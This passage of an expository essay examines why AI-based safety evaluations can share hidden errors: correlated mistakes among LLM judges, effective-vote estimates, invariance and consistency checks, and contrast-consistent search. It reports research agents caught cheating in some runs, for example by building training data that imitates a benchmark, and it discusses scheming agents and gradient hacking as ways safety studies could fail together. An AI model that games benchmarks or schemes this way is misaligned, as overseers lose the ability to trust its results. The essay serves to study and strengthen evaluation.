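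All the agents also used the same trading records. An error in those records, or an unusual ten-year period, would have affected all 150 analyses, however much their methods differed.

### Do agents run out of new ideas?

Letting the agents talk to each other may not widen the range of ideas much. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. They then converted the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed fairly close to where it began, and separate conversations stayed similar to each other. Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range of meaning.

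None of 13 attempted remedies reliably helped, including combining models from different families in one conversation. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, about 36-fold, but its score for range of meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to produce more diverse output did make separate conversations less alike, but only because each one degenerated into different nonsense. A high diversity score therefore may not mean that studies are independent.

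The study is only indirect evidence about research, however, because its agents had nothing outside the conversation to respond to, unlike agents with a dataset and a question to answer. Kong and colleagues also ran most of the remedies only three times per model, so they could have missed a modest benefit. They measured how much the conversations varied, not whether they contained errors.

### Different methods can share an error

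Suppose the ten papers in the earlier example each use a different method. One questions the new agent, another gives it chances to misbehave, a third examines the activity inside its network, and so on. If all ten interpret their results using the same false theory of how a scheming agent would behave, the odds of a fault are still 2.5 in 100. To judge whether the papers are independent, a reader needs to know which of them could still detect the fault if the theory were false, and a list of methods doesn't show that. Conversely, two studies with identical methods can have mostly separate errors if the main source of error is chance variation in the data and each study collects its own data.

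Disagreement is weak evidence of independence too. When two analyses give different estimates of the same quantity, at least one must be wrong, but both may be too high. As in the error model, the gap between them doesn't reveal a bias they share. The spread in results that Bertran and colleagues found is a useful measure of how much the conclusion depends on the analyst's choices, but not of how far the analyses are from the truth.

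The case for variety is better when the aim is discovery. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that diverse teams of AI agents would make more breakthroughs than a single brilliant model because they would search more widely and settle on an answer less quickly. One of their examples is the cause of stomach ulcers. For decades, most researchers blamed excess acid, and an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial theory, which turned out to be right.

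In a search like that, one success can be enough if other people recognize it. But a reader who counted every study based on the acid theory as a separate confirmation would have grown more confident in the wrong answer. Variety can improve a safety assessment if it leads someone to test what everyone else assumes, as the bacteria researchers did.

### Mapping the shared assumptions

Safety engineers face a similar problem when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing the Bayesian belief network, which Bloomfield and Rushby have proposed for safety cases. It is a diagram in which each uncertain claim is a point and arrows show which claims affect which others. For the ten papers, it would have one point for the fault, one for the shared assumption and one for each paper, with arrows from the fault and the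 assumption to every paper. Each paper would need a table giving the probability of a clean report in each of the four situations. A computer could then calculate the correct odds of 2.5 in 100 and how much they depend on the 0.1.

These tables grow quickly. A paper that depends on the fault and on ten yes-or-no assumptions has 2,048 possible situations, so in practice the builder has to simplify. A more serious problem is that the network includes only the connections its builder thought of. If the builder leaves out the shared assumption, the network gives 2.6 in 100,000 again, and the diagram can make that figure look more credible. A model that failed to identify an assumption when it wrote the papers may well fail to identify it again when it draws the network.

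The connections between studies can also change. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns gradient hacking, which means deliberately influencing its own training. Every paper that had set this possibility aside would become unreliable at the same time.

A partial solution is to add a point for an unknown flaw that affects every paper. In the example, even a 1% chance of a flaw that keeps all ten papers from detecting a fault would hold the odds of a fault at 0.0025 or higher, about a hundred times the figure for independent papers. The 1% would be a guess, but leaving the point out is equivalent to guessing that the chance is zero.

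### Condensing the research

Another approach is to reduce the number of papers. An agent could pick out the most important ones, but the assessment would depend on the agent's judgment of what is important. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more ambitious method called compactification. An agent would regularly write a few new research outputs that capture the findings of a large body of work. A second agent would read only these outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the first agent's score would depend on how well the second one did. People could check these outputs more easily than the original papers, and would have fewer connections to track.

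The method's weakness is that an accurate summary scores well whether or not the original papers were right. A one-page statement that all ten tests found no fault would let the second agent predict every conclusion perfectly, even if the statement omitted the shared assumption. The odds of a fault would still be 2.5 in 100, and a reader of the page would be less likely to notice why. The method would fit the problem better if the second agent also had to predict which conclusions would change if a given assumption were false.

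Both remedies are still proposals for this use. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing how well agents predict sets of related events whose outcomes are known. This test would at least show whether a model can combine correlated evidence before anyone relies on it to do so.

### When the results can be checked directly

If a single experiment could settle a question, there would be very little to combine. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose problems closer to that case. For each of ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behavior out of a small model. The variety of the agents' ideas stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, while their results kept improving. In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also improved the small model's results on a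 benchmark the agents had never seen.

Sharing a narrow range of ideas may have limited what these agents discovered, but it couldn't have made a useless method score well, because a separate program did the scoring. The tests still needed variety, because gains the agents made by working on only one benchmark didn't carry over to others.

Some shared bias could still get in. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 research runs, including attempts to build training data that imitated a benchmark. But the monitor that approved the agents' code was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the model doesn't classify as cheating. Chen and colleagues also deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about scheming by a highly capable agent, and the direct test for that would be to deploy the agent where it could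 do serious harm and see what it does.

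## Do different models trained on shared data make the same mistakes?

Chen and colleagues checked their results against a separate scoring program, which most evaluations can't do. But instead of relying on one model, an evaluator could have nine models from different companies write the scenarios or judge the transcripts, then average the results. How much this helps depends on how much of their bias the models share.

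To include this in the error model, split a model's bias b into a part c that all the available models share, and a part d that differs between models and averages zero. If M models each supply an equal share of the N contexts, then

expected squared error = c² + Var(d)/M + Var(u)/N

In the earlier worked example, the bias had a typical size of 0.05. Suppose c is 0.03 and d has a standard deviation of 0.04, which together also give 0.05. With 100 scenarios from one model, the typical error is 0.051, as before. Spreading the scenarios over nine models reduces it to 0.034, and using more models could not bring it below about 0.032. If none of the 0.05 were shared, nine models would reduce the error to 0.019. The size of d can be estimated from how much the models disagree, but the size of c cannot.

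### How often do two models pick the same wrong answer?

Multiple-choice tests make shared mistakes easy to count. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed published answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

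When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was above chance for every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

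More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, and two models one standard deviation above average would do so for about 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about five points, sharing a company added seven, and sharing a base architecture added eight. Many models there are modified versions of another developer's model, so models that share an architecture probably often share training too.

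These shared errors distort the results when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues tested several models as judges by grading the other models against each judge's own answers. This rewarded models that shared the judge's mistakes, as faulty answer keys do in model-written tests. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

Models can agree because they're right, though. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the employers' rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would be turned down by all 20. When each employer used a different model to rank applicants, the figure was about 20%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and accurate models should agree about them.

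### Correcting for accuracy

Two good models often give the same answer because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were unrelated and they picked their wrong answers at random. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with m options, it is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

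Suppose two models give the same answer to 75% of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.653 and CAPA is 0.28. If each is right only half the time, chance agreement is 0.333 and CAPA is 0.63, because the less accurate pair agrees far more often than expected from accuracy alone.

The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice. It calculates the observed agreement on a question by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the products. For chance agreement, it replaces each model's accuracy with the average probability that the model assigns to the right answer. A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

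Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. On two benchmarks, average CAPA rose with accuracy. The models are now old, but the trend is evidence against the idea that better models will be better independent checks on each other.

Without such a correction, the trend can appear reversed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense traps and found the greatest overlap in failures among weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. But its measure divides the number of questions both models fail by the number that at least one fails, so models that fail often will overlap more even if their failures are unrelated.

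Choosing a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee independence. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. The judges also favored similar models from other companies.

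### Nine judges and two votes

Kohli measured how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is equivalent to. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labeled each item, and their majority label was used as the correct answer. On 1,000 items, the average error correlation between two judges was 0.391. Under the formula for effective sample size, the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

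The result was similar on two other sets of language questions (2.35 and 2.48 votes) and on a test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers (1.99). Changing the prompt or the temperature hardly affected it. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, reducing the panel to 1.94 votes.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had the same individual error rates but their errors were independent. On the main set, the estimate was 94%, while the panel's actual accuracy was 72%. On the other two sets of language questions, the panel fell short of the estimate by 14 and 8 percentage points. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on the main set and better on the other two, though an evaluator would need an answer key to know which judge that was.

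More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and, separately, estimating which answers each judge tends to confuse, without using an answer key. Neither method closed more than 11% of the shortfall. A method that weighted judges by how their errors were correlated closed 21% on one test but did worse than a simple majority on another. These methods were limited because weighting can't help when every judge is wrong, and all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

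About half of those 51 errors were wrong choices of "contradiction", which was the right answer to only about a sixth of all the items. A tendency like this is part of c. If an evaluator used the panel to estimate how often an assistant contradicts itself, averaging the nine judges would leave much of the overestimate in place.

Human panels did better, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but the comparison favors people. Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human labels, which removes any habits that an individual annotator carries from one item to the next. The human majority also defines the right answer, so an error that most people share would count as correct. The models' errors are disagreements with that majority, and some may be reasonable, although the model panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

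### Forecasts

Forecasting questions avoid the problem of a human answer key because events settle them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, a range from earlier research rather than measured on these questions.

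The 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared bias than it looks, because both models' errors contain the same outcome. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people who know nothing about them give unrelated random forecasts around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors will correlate at 0.86. Averaging more forecasts can't remove this kind of error, but it comes from the events being unpredictable, not from a bias the forecasters share. The human range is a fair comparison only if it came from equally unpredictable questions and the same definition of error.

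Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of shared bias, since surprising outcomes in both directions should mostly cancel out over 568 questions. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but excluding the questions where this was likely left the correlation at 0.78.

### A law exam and the limit on combining models

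In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

Majority voting was much more accurate than picking a model at random, which would be right about 75% of the time on average. Voting did not improve on the best model, and Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it does not help is true only in that comparison.

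They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

The share of questions on which at least one model is right still limits the accuracy of many ways of combining models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes β (beta) for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any method that chooses one of the models' answers, such as a majority vote or a program that sends each question to the most suitable model, will get all of those questions wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. The limit doesn't apply to averaged scores, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

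Correlations between pairs of models can't determine β, the share of problems that every model fails, just as checking three papers two at a time can't show how often all three are wrong. Chen measured β directly with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The best model scored 83.6%, while choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have scored 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% of the problems. The size of the gap between the predicted and measured rates is uncertain because it rests on just 17 problems.

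Test format strongly affects β. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, and at least one model got each question right. Without the options, all the models failed the same 10 questions. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference, so multiple-choice tests make a group of models look more diverse than it is. Five language models graded the free-text answers, so an error shared by the graders could account for a few of the failures. Judging a transcript for deception is usually closer to the free-text format.

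Reaching the limit is difficult because it requires a way to identify the right answer. Chen tried four programs that choose a model for each question, and none did reliably better than always using the best model. Voting can even reduce accuracy when some members are much weaker than others. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test and two points less accurate on an easier one.

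Combining different models helped when they were about equally good. On one test, combining answers from three different models was 2.7 points more accurate on average than combining three answers from the best model. On the mathematics problems, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. On the first test, the error correlation was 0.80 between answers from the same model and 0.42 between answers from different models, so three answers from one model were worth about 1.15 independent answers, and three from different models were worth about 1.63. The mixed teams that estimated Fermi quantities improved by a similarly modest amount.

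### Are models from the same family more alike?

These studies seem to disagree about whether it matters that models come from different companies. The table's figures for Kim and colleagues are their regression estimates for two models of average accuracy. The two models have different architectures in the Hugging Face estimate and can have any architecture in the Helm estimate.

| Study | What it measured | Same family or company | Different |
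|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main set | Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, easier mix | Error correlation | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, hard test | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Same wrong answer when both err | 62% | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer when both err | 46% | 40% |

Related models are more alike than unrelated ones in every row, but the difference is small compared with the similarity between unrelated models. Kohli's figure for related models comes from only two pairs, and the three most correlated pairs on the panel each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the most correlated. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

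Manrique and colleagues found that models clustered by ability rather than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they grouped models by how often the models gave the same answer, right or wrong, so the most accurate models were bound to be grouped together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models only on shared wrong answers, and Anthropic's models and Meta's Llama models largely formed their own groups.

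The results suggest that models from the same company share more mistakes, but the effect is usually small. Evaluators gain a little by choosing models from different companies. They should certainly avoid near copies, though they can't always identify these from public information. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although no public statement connects the two.

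### Difficulty, tempting answers and faulty keys

Models could make the same errors without sharing any training data. Eckhardt and Lee proved that independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs just because some inputs are harder than others.

Kohli tested this explanation by sorting items into three levels according to how much people disagreed about them. These levels explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main set. With ten levels, the figure was between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. Ambiguity to human readers is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the test doesn't rule out a shortfall caused by items that are easy for people and hard for models.

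Goel and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by how many models got it right. They found similar CAPA values at all difficulty levels, with a slight rise for the hardest questions, and conclude that difficulty doesn't explain why better models are more alike. However, a blind spot shared by the models would also make a question count as hard, so the test can't fully separate difficulty from shared blind spots.

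Which questions are hard also varies by model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analyzed 1,348 models and found that they still differed on particular questions after allowing for each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Two of the models differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one did better on one reasoning task and the other did better on a second.

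Tempting wrong answers are a more plausible explanation for the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured. Suppose models that answer a question wrongly choose one wrong option 75% of the time and the other two 15% and 10% of the time. If two such models both answer wrongly and choose independently, they will pick the same option 59.5% of the time, almost exactly the average on Helm. The comparison with 33% and CAPA both assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and that more accurate models may choose them more often.

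*ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in several languages, varied how tempting the wrong options were. In Arabic, the options designed to be nearly right accounted for 34% of errors, and the least related ones for 27%. The difference was larger for a more capable model. In Amharic, where the models were close to guessing, each of the three kinds of wrong option accounted for about a third of errors. This supports the idea that better models agree more because they rule out the implausible options and are left with the same tempting one.

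Tempting wrong options can't explain all the shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues also used a measure that records only whether a model was right, not which wrong answer it picked, and this measure rose with accuracy too. In Chen's experiment, joint failures became more common when models had no options to choose from.

A preference for certain answer letters looks like a minor cause of shared mistakes. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) examined which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain letters, which remained when the answers moved to different letters. But this pattern depended on one very small model. Reversing the label order in Kohli's prompt changed the panel's worth only from 2.18 votes to 2.15.

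Faulty answer keys matter most when agreement is nearly total. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Seven questions out of more than 12,000 can't account for the overall pattern. The ten hardest questions in the Colombian exam were hard for different reasons. One had a misprinted option that read "thirty percent (10%)", two referred to a document that the models hadn't received, and another depended on a ruling too recent for their training data. In two others, the correct answer was "both" or "none", options the models tended to avoid.

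### Has anyone tested the training data?

Post-training seems to make models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions than among base models. They also compared models of similar accuracy but different designs, including Falcon3, which comes as both a transformer, the usual design for language models, and a Mamba model. The table shows the CAPA values, with Llama and Mistral transformers as the outside models.

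| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon transformer and outside transformers | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Falcon Mamba and outside transformers | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |

All the pairs became more similar after post-training. Goel and colleagues take the results as a sign that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Among the base versions, the two Falcon models were the closest pair, which fits that interpretation. But among the instruction-trained versions, the Falcon transformer was closer to other companies' transformers than to the Falcon Mamba model, which fits less well. The comparison includes too few models to settle much.

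It is also unclear why post-training has this effect. Developers may use similar instruction data, reward similar behavior, or train on answers from another company's model. Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer to avoid counting models trained from one another, but this doesn't exclude models trained on a competitor's outputs.

Overlap in pretraining text is the most commonly suggested cause, and it is plausible because the major models all learn from large parts of the public internet. Spiro offers indirect evidence. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters overestimated the chance of a "yes" on largely the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. But the correlation rests on only five topics and narrowly misses statistical significance. People and models were also forecasting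 the same events, so a topic where unexpectedly little happened would make both look too confident in a "yes".

None of these studies of shared errors varied the training data. *Double Trouble* (2026) did, by training bilingual models on either the same English documents or separate sets, but it compared the models' internal representations of language, not their mistakes. A direct test would train pairs of models on text that overlaps by known amounts, bring them to the same accuracy, and measure how often they fail together. Without that experiment, nobody can say how much c would fall if an evaluator used a model trained on different text.

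## What can an invariance check detect in principle?

An evaluator who can't find a model with unrelated training can still test the one she has. Suppose she moves her scenarios from hospitals to warehouses, rewords them and changes the names, and the average deception score stays at 2.1 each time. These invariance checks can reveal only biases that vary with what she changed, so the stable score isn't enough to conclude that 2.1 is about right.

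### Why a constant bias passes every comparison

In the error model, the true value θ and the shared bias b cancel when the evaluator subtracts the average from each score. They also cancel when she compares one context with another:

sⱼ − sₖ = (θ + b + uⱼ) − (θ + b + uₖ) = uⱼ − uₖ

She could compare all 4,950 pairs among her 100 scenarios, or all 499,500 pairs among 1,000, and none of the differences would contain b. A test of whether hospitals and warehouses have the same average would not detect b either.

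An invariance check detects a bias when the bias depends on the feature she varies. In the earlier example, a secret memo in every scenario lowered the measured deception rate from 20% to about 2%. If she moves the scenarios from hospitals to warehouses, the rate stays at 2% and the result passes the check. If she deletes the memo from half the scenarios, the rate is 2% with the memo and 20% without it, so the result fails. But she would only think of deleting the memo if she already suspected that it affected the rate.

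A failed invariance check doesn't show which score is right. The difference may not even come from bias, because the assistant may really deceive more in sales offices than in hospitals. A real difference can also hide a bias. If the assistant deceives more in sales offices but the judge is more lenient about sales talk, the average scores could match and the check would pass.

Sample size matters too. With 50 scenarios of each kind and a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.02. If the bias also changes by 0.02 between the two kinds, a test at the 5% level will miss the change about five times in six. More scenarios would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help detect a bias that is the same for both kinds.

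### Turning the level around

A carpenter can test a spirit level without a better one. He puts it on a shelf, takes a reading, then turns it end for end and takes another. Suppose the shelf rises by 1 millimeter per meter and the level reads 3 too high. The first reading is 1 + 3 = 4. Turning the level reverses the sign of the slope but not of the level's error, so the second reading is −1 + 3 = 2. Half the sum of the readings is 3, the level's error, and half the difference is 1, the slope of the shelf.

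In the notation of the error model,

s₁ = θ + b + u₁

s₂ = −θ + b + u₂

s₁ + s₂ = 2b + u₁ + u₂

Averaging over many such pairs removes the context-specific errors and leaves 2b, so here more contexts do help.

The evaluator can run a consistency check on her judge, which tests whether its answers obey a logical relation. She asks it to rate the claims "the assistant was honest" and "the assistant was not honest" from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The two ratings should sum to 0. Suppose the right ratings are 0.5 and −0.5, but the judge tends to agree with any statement and adds 0.3 to both. It answers 0.8 and −0.2, and she can detect the bias because the ratings sum to 0.6.

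Suppose instead that the judge has no tendency to agree but wrongly thinks that flattering omissions are honest. It rates the first claim 0.3 too high and the second 0.3 too low, so it answers 0.8 and −0.8. The sum is zero, as it would be for a perfect judge. The bias changes sign along with the truth because it depends on what the claim is about, not on how the judge answers questions. If a judge has both kinds of bias, the sum reveals only its tendency to agree.

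The reversal also has to be exact. "The assistant was dishonest" is not the exact opposite of "the assistant was honest", since a reader might think that neither describes a clumsy answer. Two low ratings could then be reasonable, and the evaluator would blame the judge for a flaw in her wording.

Reversing the sign is one case of a more general method. Suppose a change multiplies the true value by a known number a and leaves the bias alone. Ignoring context-specific error,

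b = (s₂ − a·s₁) / (1 − a)

Turning the level around corresponds to a = −1, and reading the empty bathroom scale corresponds to a = 0. An ordinary invariance check corresponds to a = 1, the only value that makes the divisor zero, so it can't recover b. Adding a known amount doesn't help either, because if the person on the faulty scale picks up a 10-kilogram weight, the reading rises by 10 kilograms, as it would on a good scale.

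### Cows on the beach

Methods for finding causes also depend on changing the right thing. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use data from several environments, such as normal cells and cells with a deliberately disabled gene. The relation between a quantity and its direct causes should be the same in every environment, unless someone interferes with the quantity itself. Their method tries every set of possible causes, discards those whose relation to the quantity changes between environments, and reports only the variables that appear in all the remaining sets.

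With a single environment, every set of variables passes the invariance check, including the empty set. The method reports only variables that appear in every passing set, so it reports no causes. Adding environments can lengthen the list of causes it can identify but never shorten it. Peters and colleagues therefore treat a lack of variation as a reason to draw no conclusion, whereas an evaluator who takes identical scores across industries as confirmation is drawing a conclusion from that lack of variation.

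*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) adapted the idea to machine learning. Its example is a program that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photos stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the program learns to recognize the background and fails when it sees a cow on a beach. Suppose pastures appear in 80% of the cow photos from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass then differs between the countries, but the link between cows and their shape stays the same. The method looks for a description of the photos for which the same classifier is best in both countries, and that description should leave out the grass.

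If the figure were 80% in both countries, that comparison would give no reason to reject grass as a cue. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that two random subsets of one dataset don't count as different environments, because both follow the same distribution. An evaluator who divides one generator's scenarios into hospitals and warehouses may have the same problem. The settings differ, but if every scenario includes a memo, the two groups are a single environment for testing the memo's influence.

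### How much variation is enough?

Even when the misleading relation does vary, a few environments may not be enough. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that, in a simple linear case, the method succeeds if there are more environments than dimensions in which the misleading features can vary. If there are 50 such dimensions, 51 environments are enough, but with 50 environments the solution still relies on misleading features. Arjovsky and colleagues had been more hopeful because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

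The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can come very close to meeting the method's requirements, and behave almost exactly like the right predictor in the training environments, yet have close to zero accuracy in sufficiently different environments where the misleading relation is reversed.

The practical version of the method can also fail because it tests a weaker condition than the one its users care about. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the problem to two clues, the shape of a handwritten digit and its color. The shape gives the wrong label 10% of the time in every environment. The color gives the wrong label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test. The table shows the prediction error, which is 0.5 for a predictor that ignores both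 clues.

| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled data | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariance method | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The full method ignores color and does equally well everywhere. The practical version requires only that rescaling the predictions would not improve them in either training environment. A predictor that uses color can meet that requirement, and in this example it does worse on the test than a predictor produced by ordinary training. Kamath and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments.

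These results concern methods that train a predictor, so we can't infer from the number 51 how many industries an evaluator needs. But they show that a result can pass many comparisons because the comparisons are too similar, or because the condition they test is too easy to meet.

### Questionnaires and anchor items

Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare two groups on a questionnaire. They want to know whether the questions work the same way in both groups, a property called measurement invariance. On a depression questionnaire, for example, a question is biased if equally depressed people tend to answer it differently depending on their group. But nobody can directly observe how depressed someone is, and the usual estimate comes from the same questionnaire.

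On item i, the average difference between the groups is δ + dᵢ, where δ is the real difference in depression and dᵢ is the item's bias. Suppose a translator makes one of ten items sound milder, so that people agree with it more readily and score half a point higher. That item will stand out from the other nine. If the translator makes all ten milder in this way, every item will show the same gap and the group will look more depressed, because adding half a point to δ and subtracting it from every dᵢ leaves the data unchanged.

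The usual solution is to choose some *anchor items* and assume they are unbiased. The anchors put both groups on a common scale, so the psychologist can test the other items against them. A few biased anchors don't necessarily ruin the analysis, but it becomes less reliable as their share grows.

The same applies to a researcher who compares simulated respondents with real people. If the model's answers are half a point too cheerful on every item, comparing the items with each other won't reveal the bias. To separate that bias from a real difference in mood, she needs some items for which she already knows how the two groups should compare.

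### Truth, Alice and bananas

Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a method intended to use consistency to find out what a language model knows without labeled answers. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model one version ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". A small program called a probe then reads the model's internal activity for each version and outputs a probability. Training pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1 and to be far from 0.5. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth would satisfy these conditions and that few other features would.

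Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, satisfies the consistency and confidence conditions equally well. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest. A probe can output h for the "Yes" version of a question and 1 − h for the "No" version. The two outputs always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the probe gets a perfect score.

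The proof shows that such probes are possible but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this with movie reviews. The probe was supposed to learn whether each review was positive. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). In many runs, it had instead learned to identify the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Two simpler methods that didn't use the consistency condition failed in the same ways.

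Alice's opinion passes the check for the same reason as the judge's mistaken view of flattery. If she thinks a review is positive, she also thinks it is not negative, so negating the claim reverses her opinion just as it reverses the truth. The inserted words and opinions were artificial, and one instruction-trained model needed Alice to repeat her opinion several times before the effect was clear. The methods also did well on ordinary prompts, but that doesn't show that consistency was the reason.

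Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the existing methods were insufficient and proposed sanity checks for later ones. They expected more sophisticated methods to have a related difficulty in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would believe.

### "The intersection of independent lies"

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether agreement between models is evidence. Levins (1966) pointed out in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that every model in his field contains false simplifications, so a result might depend on one of them. He recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a central biological assumption. If they agree, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that the result probably doesn't depend on the details of the simplifications.

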